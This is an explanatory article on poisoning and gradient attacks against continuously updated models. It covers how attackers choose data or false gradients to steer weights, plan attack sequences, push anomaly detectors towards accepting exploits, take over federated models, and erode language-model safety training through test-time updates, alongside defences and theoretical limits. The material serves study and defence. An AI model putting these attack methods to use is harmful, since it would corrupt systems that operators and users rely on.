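# Adversarial gradient attacks on continuously updated models and how they could be prevented

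## How a continuously updated model learns and where an attacker can intervene

Training sets the numbers, called weights, that a machine learning model uses to compute its answers. Most developers freeze the weights before releasing a model, but a continuously updated model keeps training on data that arrives while people use it. For example, a spam filter may adjust when users report a message, and a recommender may adjust to the day's clicks. This keeps the model current, but it also lets strangers supply some of the training data. An attacker can choose that data to change the weights in ways the model's owner does not want.

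*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* describes large language models as "deployed as mostly static artifacts", and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job changes none of its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the appeal of continuous updates with a coding assistant, trained in January, that knows nothing of software libraries released in March and repeats a mistake its user has corrected a hundred times. But later updates change the same weights that hold the model's safety training, so the results of a test it passed before release may no longer hold six months later. Even honest data can cause this by accident, and an attacker can cause it deliberately.

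### The update rule

Nearly all continuous updating comes down to one line of arithmetic, repeated:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(θ(t), data)

Here θ(t) is the list of weights after t updates. In a simple spam filter, it holds one number per word, positive for words that suggest spam and negative for words that suggest ordinary mail. The data is whatever has just arrived, such as an email and a user's report that it is spam. The loss, ℓ, measures how wrong the current weights are on that email. It is large if the filter gave a 5% chance of spam and small if it gave 95%. The gradient, ∇ℓ, is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and the minus sign makes the weights move in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets how far they move.

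*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies this rule with logistic regression, a simple classifier for which each weight's update is the learning rate times the error times the input. Suppose the filter gives an email containing the word "invoice" a 20% chance of being spam, and a user then reports it as spam. The error is 0.8, so with η = 0.1, the weights for "invoice" and every other word in the email rise by 0.08.

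*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes an attack on the SpamBayes filter in which the attacker adds words from legitimate email to spam. Because the filter learns from all the words in a message, training on this spam makes it give legitimate email a higher spam score. SpamBayes counts words instead of following a gradient, but an attacker can influence a gradient-trained model in the same way, by choosing the content of its training examples. Every label in this attack can be correct, since the messages really are spam.

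Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, use an even smaller model, with a single weight that tracks the average of the numbers it receives. Without an optional term that shrinks the weight towards zero, the update rule is θ(t+1) = (1 − η)θ(t) + ηz(t), where θ(t) is the weight, η is the learning rate and z(t) is the newest number. If the estimate starts at 10 and η = 0.1, one false report of 100 moves it to 19. Each honest report of 10 then closes a tenth of the gap, so after ten of them the estimate is still about 13.1. A smaller learning rate would reduce the damage from a false report, but it would also slow learning from honest ones.

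### Four forms of continuous updating

The simplest way to update a model continuously is online gradient descent on a stream. Examples arrive one at a time or in small batches, and the model takes one gradient step on each before moving to the next. Malware detectors and recommenders can work this way, and an attacker can intervene by adding examples to the stream. Ordinary training shuffles its data, so a poisoner cannot know when the model will train on a given example. A stream keeps the examples in order, and *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this.

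In federated learning, the data never leaves the participants' devices. A server sends the current weights to a group of participants, each computes a gradient on their own data and sends it back, and the server adds the gradients together and uses the result to update the weights. This protects privacy, but it also helps an attacker in two ways. Every participant receives the weights, and the server receives only lists of numbers, which, as Pang and colleagues note, are much harder to screen than images because a human moderator can't usefully inspect them by eye.

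Test-time adaptation updates a model on the unlabelled inputs it has to classify, to help it cope with conditions that its training data lacked, such as fog on a camera. With no labels to measure error against, the method needs another loss. *Tent* (2020) uses the entropy of the model's predictions, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives each class. A 50/50 split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a more confident 90/10 split has 0.33. Each step against the gradient lowers the entropy, which makes the model more confident. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the model can become more confident in a wrong prediction.

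Language models have a version of this, usually called test-time training. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines it as having the model take a few gradient steps on the user's request, or on a few related examples, and answer with the adapted weights. The system then discards those weights and restores the originals.

The fourth form is periodic retraining on user feedback. The operator collects users' reactions, converts them into rewards and trains a new version that is more likely to produce rewarded outputs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the code-editor company Cursor can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Batching the updates lets the operator add a gate, a check that the data or the new weights must pass before anything changes for users. It also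 blurs the line between continuous updating and ordinary product releases. A company that freezes its model but trains the next one on this year's ratings is running the same process more slowly, so someone who submits false ratings mainly has to wait longer for them to affect the model.

A frozen model can also improve by keeping notes, without any change to its weights. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gave agents an external memory of written rules distilled from feedback, and their success rates rose. Notes can be false or malicious too, but an operator can delete a bad note, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of learning by training the model on a fact and then asking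 about it without including the fact in the prompt, so any effect of the training must be in the weights.

### Evasion and poisoning

A spammer can misspell a drug's name to get one message past the filter, which is called evasion, or send messages in order to change the filter, which is called poisoning. Both attacks can use gradients, but they take them with respect to different variables.

An evasion attack alters the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓℓ, which measures how the loss changes as the input changes. For an image, it gives the direction in which to adjust each pixel slightly to increase the loss most. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ that makes the loss as large as possible while staying within a small distance ε of the original x, so that a person would notice nothing odd. In its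 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the methods from a single gradient step to repeated steps, with the input kept within ε of x after each one.

A poisoner needs the gradient with respect to the weights, ∇ℓ in the update rule, and the input is merely the means of producing it. The attacker begins with a loss of their own, which is low when the model misbehaves as they wish. They then search for training data whose gradient points the same way as the gradient of that private loss. When the model takes its normal step to reduce its error on the poisoned data, the step reduces the attacker's loss as well. Goldblum and colleagues describe this as gradient alignment, the principle behind an image-poisoning method named Witches' Brew. The victim's own training procedure does the work. (Planning a whole sequence of such inputs is a harder optimisation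 problem.)

All this assumes that the inputs a model answers and the data it trains on are separate. Test-time adaptation removes the separation. Write a frozen model's answer as f(x; θ), and the user's input x appears once. Write the answer of a model that first adapts to x, and it becomes

f(x; θ − η∇ℓ(θ, x))

where x appears twice, as the thing to classify and as training data. An attacker who alters x changes the answer along both routes at once, so the attack is evasion and poisoning together.

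An attacker can also change other people's answers, because vision models commonly adapt to a batch of inputs at a time and use the same adapted weights for everyone in the batch. If 10 images in a batch of 200 come from an attacker, the model processes the other 190 with weights that the attacker helped to set. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) identifies this dependence on other users' inputs as the weakness, and *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) accordingly scores an attack by the errors it causes on honest users' inputs. In the language-model setting of Antonelli and colleagues, the system resets the weights after each answer, so the harm stays within the attacker's own session. The attack works by poisoning, but like evasion it doesn't affect other users. For a defender, asking whose answers change and for how long is probably more useful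 than asking about the mechanism.

### Poisoned data and false gradients

Strictly, a gradient attack targets a system that collects gradients from participants, such as federated learning, though people sometimes use the term loosely for any attack that exploits gradients. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) defines three kinds of attack. In data poisoning, a participant fabricates a dataset and then follows the protocol. In a gradient attack, the participant skips the data and sends the server whatever gradient serves their purpose. In a model attack, which falls between the two, the participant fixes a false local model and computes everything else from it as instructed. NIST uses a broader term, model poisoning, for attacks in which the adversary controls the weights or sends malicious updates.

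If the spam filter records only whether each word appears in an email, a single email can move a word's weight by at most η, because the error never exceeds 1. However, a participant who writes the gradient directly can enter a value of 1,000 for that word. Clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, prevents such large values but doesn't stop a false gradient of ordinary length.

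A gradient attacker can also send a different false gradient in each round. This makes the attack more dangerous and, Farhadkhani and colleagues argue, more likely to attract suspicion. A data poisoner, by contrast, can hand over the entire dataset and prove that they ran every calculation as the rules require. In content moderation, where honest people disagree about what is abusive, the poisoner can also claim that the labels are a sincere opinion, and any defence that discards such labels as outliers will discard real minority views along with them.

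In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can contribute training data but does not control its labels. NIST gives the example of malware classifiers, where an attacker can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence platform, but the labels come from antivirus signatures or another external process.

### Describing an attacker

Claims about how dangerous poisoning is, or how well a defence works, mean little unless we specify what the attacker wants and can do.

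An availability attack aims to make the model generally useless. A targeted attack changes behaviour only on chosen inputs. Goldblum and colleagues cite one that makes a speech recogniser get a particular digit wrong when a particular person says it. A backdoor attack plants a trigger, such as a small patch on an image, and the model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. NIST notes that backdoors require control of both the training data and the later inputs. This requirement is not hard to meet with a continuously updated model, since an ordinary user may supply both. Targeted attacks can be harder to detect than availability attacks because they may barely change routine accuracy figures, where availability attacks usually show up.

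An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the current weights and the update rule, to black-box, where they can only submit queries and read the answers. White-box access is close to the default in federated learning, because the server distributes the weights. In other settings, an attacker without the weights can craft poisoned data on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. They can also try to infer hidden parameters from the model's answers, which Bose and colleagues cite as a reason not to rely on secrecy.

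The poisoning share is the fraction of the update data, or of the participants, that the attacker controls. In the running-average example, an attacker who supplies 5% of the numbers, always sending 100 when the honest value is 10, holds the estimate at 14.5 on average. Reported shares can be hard to compare because the denominator varies. Pang and colleagues calculate the share for one of their experiments, which had 40 clean passes through the data followed by 2 passes in which the attacker could alter every example. The share is 2/42, or 4.76%, over the model's whole history, but 100% over the period of the attack. Bose and colleagues instead define the share as a fixed probability, at every step, that the next example is the attacker's.

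Continuous updating mostly changes when an attacker can choose the poisoned data. A static attacker prepares all of it before training begins, while a dynamic attacker watches the model and chooses each new example in response. The gradient an example produces depends on the current weights, so data tuned to January's model may push March's in a different direction, and only a dynamic attacker can correct for that. Bose and colleagues cite earlier work in which dynamic attackers were significantly more powerful than static ones, and they see the risk in models that learn from human feedback as it comes in. Most published attacks are static, according to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), so much of the literature applies only partly to continuously updated models.

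Attacks on a data stream differ in how much the attacker knows about future data. Wang and colleagues analyse a "semi-online" attacker who knows the entire stream in advance, can insert a limited number of examples anywhere, and cares only about the final model. Their "fully-online" attacker knows only the data that has arrived so far, can add examples only at set positions, and tries to raise the model's error on clean data throughout. They chose the semi-online attacker for their proofs because it is easier to analyse. A proof that a defence stops such a well-informed attacker is strong evidence for the defence, but an attack that requires knowing the future is much weaker evidence of danger in practice.

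## Theory: how chosen data steers the weights

A poisoner tries to change a model's answer to one input by getting the model to train on another. For a single small update, the effect depends on how the gradients on the two examples align. Most of the later theory extends this analysis to attackers who act many times.

### The effect of one update

Call the poisoned example p, and call the example whose answer the attacker wants to spoil z. Training on p moves the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(p), where ∇ℓ(p) is short for the gradient of the loss on p at the current weights. If the move is small, the loss on z changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved:

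ℓ(θ′, z) − ℓ(θ, z) ≈ ⟨∇ℓ(z), θ′ − θ⟩ = −η⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(p)⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two gradients together weight by weight and adding up the results. When the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the inner product is positive and training on p also improves the model on z, which is how ordinary training generalises. When they point in broadly opposite directions, training on p makes the model worse on z, so the attacker looks for an example whose gradient opposes the gradient on z. An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer can instead label z with that answer and use the gradient alignment described earlier.

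*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, uses the same formula to derive TracIn, a method for finding which training examples shaped a given answer. TracIn adds up these inner products over saved copies of the model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) calls the examples that raise the loss on a test point "opponents", and a poisoner creates such examples deliberately.

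The formula is an approximation. Pang and colleagues give its error as on the order of η², so halving the learning rate roughly quarters the error. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because modern models train on batches of up to millions of examples. In a batch of 100, the update averages 100 gradients, so one poisoned example has a hundredth of the effect unless its gradient is unusually large. Some training methods also rescale each weight's step separately, which can even change the sign of the effect, so an attacker needs to know which method the victim uses.

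To find a good p, the attacker can start from any candidate and improve it. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings* (Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, 2019) uses the chain rule to calculate how a small change to each feature of p would affect the damage after the next update. The attacker adjusts p accordingly and repeats. If the model updates once per example, the attacker only has to predict one update for each candidate. Poisoning a fixed training set is harder because the attacker has to predict the outcome of a whole training run for each candidate.

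This requires the current weights, and Collinge and colleagues warn that the one-step attack may work poorly if unknown honest examples arrive between the poisoned ones. Before designing each new point, their attacker therefore trains a copy of the model on a random sample of honest data plus the poison made so far, which keeps the poison from depending too closely on one set of weights.

### A worked example

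A logistic regression with a single weight θ gives an input x the probability σ(θx) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx)) of having the label 1. The gradient of its loss is the error times the input, (σ(θx) − y)x. Suppose θ = 1, η = 0.1, and every honest example has x = 1 and y = 1. The model gives the honest input a 73% chance of having the label 1. The gradient is −0.269, so one honest update raises θ by 0.027.

Now the attacker sends x = 3 with the label y = 0. The model had assigned a 95% probability to the label 1, so the gradient is 0.953 × 3 = 2.858, and θ drops from 1 to about 0.714. That step is 10.6 times as long as an honest step from the same starting point, because the input is three times as large and the error is about three and a half times as large. Getting back to 1 takes only ten honest steps, since they lengthen as the model gets worse. The false label isn't essential, because x = −3 with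 the label 1 has the same gradient.

The inner product of the two gradients is −0.269 × 2.858 = −0.769, so the formula predicts that the loss on the honest example will rise by 0.077. It actually rises by 0.085. With η = 0.01, the prediction would be within about 1%.

If one point in four is poisoned, θ settles around 0. At that value, each honest point pushes θ up by 0.05 and each poisoned point pushes it down by 0.15, so three honest points cancel one poisoned point. The model then gives every input a 50% chance, which is no better than guessing. An attacker who can send larger inputs needs to poison a smaller share of the data. With x = 30, one poisoned point in 31 balances the honest data at θ = 0.

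Suppose the operator now clips gradients to length 1. Honest gradients in this example never exceed 1, so clipping doesn't change them, but the first poisoned point now lowers θ only to 0.9. With one point in four poisoned, the honest and poisoned updates balance when the honest gradient has length 1/3, where the model gives the honest input a probability of 2/3. The model still gets the answer right, but with less confidence. The attacker can still reduce the model to chance, but now needs to poison one point in three, and sending x = 30 no longer helps.

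For any poisoning share ν up to one third, the clipped model's error on honest data settles at ν/(1 − ν). A clipping limit of 0.5 would force the attacker to supply half the data. But in a realistic model, a limit that tight would also shorten the gradients of unfamiliar honest examples, which the model has the most to learn from.

### Planning a sequence of updates

The attacker in the example sends the same point indefinitely. An attacker who varies the poisoned points has a harder problem, because each point changes the weights and therefore the gradients of all later data.

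Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, give the attacker a stream of T examples and permission to alter at most K of them. The semi-online attacker again cares only about the final model, and the fully online one about the total harm over all T steps, but in this earlier paper both know the whole stream in advance. The effect of altering example i on the harm F at a later time t is a chain of factors:

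∂F(θ(t))/∂x(i) = ∂F/∂θ(t) · ∂θ(t)/∂θ(t−1) · … · ∂θ(i+2)/∂θ(i+1) · ∂θ(i+1)/∂x(i)

The last factor is the immediate change that the altered example makes to the weights. Each middle factor measures how much of that change survives one more update. In the worked example, an honest update at θ = 1 preserves about 98% of any earlier change, so the effect of a poisoned example fades slowly, and its effect on the final weights depends on where it appears in the stream.

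Checking every set of K positions would take far too long, so Wang and Chaudhuri try three patterns. The attacker can repeatedly alter whichever example has the steepest gradient, alter a run of consecutive examples, or alter a burst at the start and then one example at regular intervals. The burst suits the fully online goal because a model that goes wrong early does harm at every later step.

The method assumes a linear classifier, inputs confined to a fixed range, and an attacker who knows the weights, the defences and the honest data that will arrive later. Knowledge of future data is the hardest of these to accept, but without it the attacker can't calculate the middle factors, which depend on that data. Even with it, the search follows gradients uphill and may miss the best attack, so the greatest possible damage may exceed what the search finds.

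Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, replace knowledge of the future with forecasts. They treat poisoning as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics concerned with steering a system over time. At each step the attacker sees the current weights and the next honest example, and decides what to pass on in its place. Each step has a cost:

cost = λ × (how far the model is from what the attacker wants) + (how much the attacker altered the example)

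Here λ sets how much the goal matters relative to the effort. Each step of delay multiplies a cost by a discount factor γ, such as 0.99, so later costs count for less. The attacker wants a policy, a rule for choosing each alteration, that minimizes the expected total cost.

Finding the best policy would require the probability distribution of the honest data, so the attacker estimates it from the examples seen so far. The attacker then samples a sequence of future examples from the estimate, plans a series of alterations for that sequence, and carries out only the first. When the next real example arrives, the attacker plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

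Zhang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a learner that tracks the centres of two clusters of numbers. The true centres are −1 and +1, the learner starts at −2 and +2, and the attacker wants to move it to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 for a greedy attacker, who minimises only the current step's cost. The planning attacker reduced it to 1,265, less than 1% above the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew the entire future. The planner made large alterations early on, then smaller ones to hold the centres in place.

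They also prove a general limit on that loss. If the estimated distribution differs from the true one by ε, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability, the attacker's extra cost is at most γCε/(1 − γ)², where C is the largest possible cost of one step. With γ = 0.99, no policy can cost more than 100C, so the limit rules nothing out until ε falls below about 0.01. By their formula for sample sizes, an attacker facing a dataset of 100 distinct examples would need more than a million observations to get ε that low. In their experiments, the planner had 1,000 observations and did nearly as well as the all-knowing attacker wherever it could look far enough ahead. The evidence that attackers don't need to know the future data therefore comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

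This formulation still assumes that the attacker sees the weights at every step and can alter every example, and that the distribution of honest data never changes. If the data drifts, the estimate goes out of date. The method also needs too much computation to apply directly to a large neural network. Zhang and colleagues allowed the planner up to 24 hours to attack 300 updates on data with at most 30 features.

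Pang and colleagues describe an attacker who plans ahead for a different purpose, to avoid being noticed. A greedy attacker lowers accuracy a little at every step, so an operator who watches accuracy can intervene. Their attacker instead spends many updates changing θ so that the gradient on a chosen later batch will strongly oppose the gradient on ordinary data. Meanwhile, the poison's gradient stays close to that of clean data, so accuracy holds up. One update on the chosen batch then wrecks the model, even if that batch is clean. The attacker has to know the batch in advance or supply it.

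All of these methods assume small gradient steps. An operator might instead train the model fully on each new dataset, with a penalty for moving too far from the old weights. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse this case as a contest in which the attacker adds noise to the data and the defender sets the penalty. They replace the inner product with a matrix that converts a change in the data into a change in the trained weights. The attacker does best by concentrating the noise in the direction that most harms performance across all the tasks so far. The calculation is exact if the loss is quadratic, as in linear regression with squared error, and approximate for neural networks.

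### Where a sustained attack settles

In the clusters example a greedy attacker achieved almost nothing, but *Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) found greedy attacks nearly as good as those of an attacker who knows the future. The results probably differ because the two greedy attackers weigh future benefits differently. Altering an example carries an immediate penalty, while the benefit is spread over many later steps, so an attacker who counts only the next step's benefit barely alters the data. The paper's greedy attacker also looks one step ahead, but multiplies the benefit by a constant that stands in for all the later steps. For a linear model the right constant is the number of features divided by the learning rate, which came to 50 in the paper's simulations. With that correction, an attacker doesn't need computationally intensive planning.

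The model has three parties: a teacher who supplies true labels, a student who learns from them, and an attacker who intercepts them. The attacker replaces each true label y with a blend, (1 − a)y + ay*, where y* is the label the attacker wants the student to give. Setting a = 0 leaves the true label unchanged, while a = 1 replaces it with y*. The attacker's loss is the student's remaining distance from the target plus a tampering penalty of C times a².

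With large batches, a linear student eventually learns whatever blend it receives, so it ends up a fraction a of the way from the teacher to the attacker's target. The attacker therefore minimises Ca² + (1 − a)² by choosing a = 1/(1 + C).

If the attacker wants every classification reversed, the student's weights end up as (1 − 2a) times the teacher's. When C drops from 1.1 to 0.9, that factor goes from 0.048 to −0.053, and the student goes from classifying everything correctly to getting everything wrong. Margiotta and colleagues call 1/C the attack strength. Accuracy falls from 100% to 0% as the strength passes 1, even though the weights change smoothly. An operator who monitors only accuracy would see nothing until that drop, but the shrinking size of the student's outputs would reveal the attack earlier.

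Smaller batches help the greedy attacker, who applies one value of a to the whole batch. With one example per batch, the attacker can tailor the tampering to that example, and at C = 1 the student ends up on average 75% of the way to the target. This falls to 55% with ten examples per batch and 50% with very large batches. An attacker who tailors every label separately moves the student 75% of the way at any batch size.

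In large batches, controlling only a fraction ρ of the labels has the same effect as multiplying the cost C by 1/ρ. This result assumes the attacker can submit labels of any size. To move the student halfway to the target with 10% of the labels, the attacker needs a = 5. If the target is the true label with its sign reversed, the attacker must then submit −9 times the true value. If the system rejects labels beyond the attacker's target, the student can move at most a fraction ρ of the way there, so reversing its answers takes more than half the labels. The attacker in the worked example needed only a quarter of the data because they chose the inputs as well as the labels.

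The exact results assume squared error, independent examples from a fixed distribution and no defence. The finite-batch formulas also assume normally distributed inputs. Small neural networks followed the linear predictions closely in simulation, and image classifiers showed a similar collapse, but no theorem covers either case.

The cost C is also difficult to measure in a real system. A poisoning share is easier to estimate, and in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) had already worked out exactly what an attacker can achieve with a given share against one simple kind of intrusion detector. The detector stores the average, or centre, of past network traffic and raises an alarm for anything further than a radius r from it. Each time the detector accepts a new point, it moves the centre towards that point using the running-average rule from the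 previous section, with η = 1/n, where n is the number of points in its memory.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular exploit that lies outside the radius. Points outside the radius don't count as normal traffic, so the attacker's best option is to send points exactly on the boundary, on the side facing the exploit. Each one moves the centre r/n closer to the exploit.

If only such points arrive, the centre has moved i/n radii after i of them. If the detector keeps every point, so that n grows, the centre moves at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is the number of points at the start. With n = 1,000, moving the centre five radii takes 5,000 points if n stays fixed and about 147,000 if the detector keeps every point. But keeping every point also stops the detector from adapting to real changes in traffic.

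A shrinking learning rate isn't always safer. Wang and Chaudhuri report that classifiers with rapidly shrinking rates were easier to attack. Their attacker can alter the beginning of the stream, when the rate is high, and by the time honest data arrives the rate is too low to repair the damage. By contrast, the attacker that Kloft and Laskov study starts only after the centre has been calculated from n honest points.

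The picture improves a good deal when the attacker controls only a share ν of the traffic. Each poisoned point pushes the centre out by 1/n of a radius, and each honest point pulls it back by 1/n of the distance it has moved. The two balance, on average, at

displacement = ν/(1 − ν) radii

and the expected displacement never exceeds this, however long the attack goes on. It is the same expression as in the clipped logistic regression, and for the same reason: a limit on each poisoned push, set against an honest pull that grows with the damage. At ν = 5% the centre moves about a twentieth of a radius.

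Whether that is safe depends on how far outside the radius the exploits lie. Kloft and Laskov used recorded web traffic and 20 types of exploit, and found that most needed a displacement of less than a fifth of a radius and that the attacker would have to control between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic. For one exploit, the theory gave a threshold of 15.2%, and in simulation the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

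This analysis assumes the attacker knows the detector's exact state, because anyone who can eavesdrop on the same traffic can reconstruct it. The bound depends more on the detector accepting every honest point. As the centre moves, some honest traffic falls outside the radius. That traffic raises false alarms and stops pulling the centre back, so the attack can accelerate. Kloft and Laskov restore a bound by having the operator switch off learning and return to a safe state once the false-alarm rate passes a limit α. The displacement then stays below (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)) on average. For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this limit is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053.

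Both bounds also assume that honest traffic keeps the same average throughout, but operators let a detector forget old data because that average changes. When it does, honest points no longer pull the centre back to where it started, and the proof doesn't bound how far an attacker could push the centre while the change hides the attack.

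## Theory: what no defence can guarantee

Kloft and Laskov could bound the damage to their detector because each false point moved it only slightly. No such limit applies when a server averages gradients from many participants. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single participant who can send any gradient controls the average completely.

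Suppose n participants send gradients V(1) to V(n), and the last of them wants the average to equal some vector U. That participant sends

V(n) = nU − (V(1) + … + V(n−1))

When the server adds up the gradients, the honest ones cancel, leaving nU, which the server divides by n to get U. For example, if nine honest participants each send 1 for a certain model weight and the attacker wants an average of −1, the attacker sends −19. An attacker can also control any other fixed weighted sum in which their gradient has a nonzero weight.

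This attacker knows what everyone else sent and can send numbers of any size. If the server clipped every gradient to length 1, the average in the example could not fall below 0.8. So the proof rules out plain averaging, but not aggregation rules that shrink or discard extreme values.

### Replacing false gradients with false data

Many operators collect data instead of gradients. Some researchers have also argued that false gradients are an unrealistic threat even in federated learning, where the participants are often trusted machines. Farhadkhani and colleagues reply that, under certain conditions, an attacker can get the same result with fabricated data as with false gradients.

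They study personalised federated learning, in which each user n has a local model θ(n) and all users share a global model ρ. Training minimises

Σ (loss of θ(n) on user n's data) + Σ λ‖ρ − θ(n)‖²

where ‖ρ − θ(n)‖ is the distance between the two models. The second sum, called the regulariser, pulls the local models and the global model together, and λ sets how strongly. In each round, a user updates their local model and sends the server the gradient of their own regulariser term, 2λ(ρ − θ(n)). The global model settles at the average of the local ones.

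The main condition is called local PAC* learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the asterisk marks a version that ignores computing time. Each honest user has a preferred model, which determines how they label their data, perhaps with some noise. Learning is locally PAC* if, for any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ, honest users who supply enough data get local models within ε of their preferred ones with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold whatever the other users send, although the amount of data needed may depend on what they send. The property gives honest users a reason to take part, but it also means the system will learn whatever false model an attacker uses to label data.

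The theorem also requires a constant learning rate and a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl so that gradient descent can't get stuck anywhere but the bottom. If an attacker can bring the global model to a chosen target by sending false gradients that settle to a fixed value, then some fabricated dataset will bring the model as close to that target as the attacker likes. The converse also holds.

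The proof goes through a false local model. Once the gradient attack has settled, the global model has stopped at the target, so the attacker's final gradient g must exactly cancel the sum of the honest gradients. The attacker then looks for a fixed local model that would produce g if they followed the protocol. With the squared regulariser, it is

θ(false) = target − g/(2λ)

With this model in place, the pulls on the global model balance at the target. Because of convexity, they balance nowhere else, so training must end there. Finally, the attacker uses the false model to label many random inputs. By local PAC* learning, the system learns a model very close to the false one from these data, and the small remaining error barely moves the global model.

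For example, suppose each model is a single number, and ten honest users have enough data to hold their local models at 0. An attacker who wants a global model of 1 needs a false local model of 11, since the average of ten zeros and an 11 is 1. With a thousand honest users, the false model would have to be 1,001. In linear regression, a single fabricated example can be enough to produce the false model, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label with the square of that number. A basic outlier check could therefore catch it. The attacker can avoid large inputs by using more examples, roughly the square of the number of users.

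Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression are locally PAC*, provided the system adds up the losses on a user's examples instead of averaging them. Adding gives users with more data more influence, which they defend on grounds of accuracy. In a test with one user who had 60,000 images, many of them mislabelled, and ten users who had 10 images each, a global linear model reached 80% accuracy with adding and 55% with averaging. An operator who capped each user's influence would lose some of that benefit, but the proof would no longer apply, because extra data would not guarantee anyone their preferred model.

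The result doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes, so a user has no single preferred list for the system to recover. The theory can still apply to a network's last layer if the operator freezes the rest and the attacker can construct inputs that produce the required internal values.

The theorem also compares only the end points of training. A continuously updated model may never settle, and the proof does not construct poisoned data to match false gradients that keep changing. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) reports that the two kinds of attack allow similar guarantees about error on the training data, but that experiments consistently show worse performance on unseen data when participants send false gradients than when they poison their data. The paper proves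 a corresponding gap for convex losses by analysing stability, which measures how much the trained model depends on any one training example. An attacker who can only poison data may therefore be able to reach the same target but do less harm in the worst case.

### The counter-gradient attack

The attacker in Blanchard's proof has to know what everyone else is sending. Farhadkhani and colleagues describe a counter-gradient attack that estimates it from information every participant receives. The server's last update moved the global model by the learning rate η times the sum of all the gradients. The attacker knows η, both versions of the global model and their own gradient, so they can work out the sum of everyone else's. They assume that the others will send much the same in the next round, and report

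g = (ρ − target)/η − (the others' previous sum)

The first term moves the global model to the target, and the second cancels the other users' gradients. With the squared regulariser, a smooth convex loss and a small enough learning rate, the global model provably converges exactly to the target. The proof also assumes that honest users fully refit their local models in every round, so that their gradients change gradually and last round's sum is close to the current one.

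In a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, ten honest users had 6,000 images each. The attacker's target model classified each digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. The attack took over the global model. Farhadkhani and colleagues then converted the attack into poisoned data, and 2,000 fabricated images outweighed the 60,000 honest ones. They placed these images near the boundaries between digits, where a label gives the most information about the boundary's correct position. Some pixels had values that no real image could have, but a version restricted to valid values worked equally well with many more images.

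Removing the square from the regulariser, so that it becomes λ‖ρ − θ(n)‖, stopped the attack in the MNIST test. The squared regulariser makes a user's pull on the global model grow with the distance between the local and global models, so an attacker can pull very hard by using an extreme false model. Removing the square limits the length of each pull to λ, whatever the distance, and the server can reject anything longer. In the example with ten honest users at 0, the global model then stays at 0 wherever the attacker's model is.

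That doesn't prove that every attack would fail. The unsquared regulariser behaves like a geometric median, which extends the median from single numbers to vectors, and Farhadkhani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that users can still gain slightly by misreporting to a geometric median. The protection also weakens when honest users disagree. If five honest users have models at 0 and five have models at 1, an attacker can place the global model anywhere between 0 and 1 by putting their own model there.

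### Honest disagreement limits every defence

A better rule could reduce the attacker's influence in that last example, but no rule could remove it. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022) gives a short proof that compares two situations the server cannot tell apart.

Suppose a server must estimate the average of the numbers sent by honest participants, when up to ten of the 100 participants may send false ones. It receives 90 zeros and ten ones. If the ten ones are false, the honest average is 0. If ten of the zeros are false instead, the honest numbers are 80 zeros and ten ones, and their average is 0.111. The server receives the same numbers in both cases and must give the same answer, so its error is at least 0.056 in one of them. In general, if f of N participants are false and the honest vectors can lie anywhere within a distance Δ of the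 origin, no rule can guarantee an error below fΔ/(N − f).

If the server always discards the ten ones as outliers, it gets the right answer when they are false but ignores an honest minority when they aren't. This does little harm with handwritten digits, since honest people rarely disagree about which digit they see. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that people complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time with different names, and a language model trained on their text has to learn from all of them. Honest gradients can also differ even when people agree, because each person supplies only a small sample of data.

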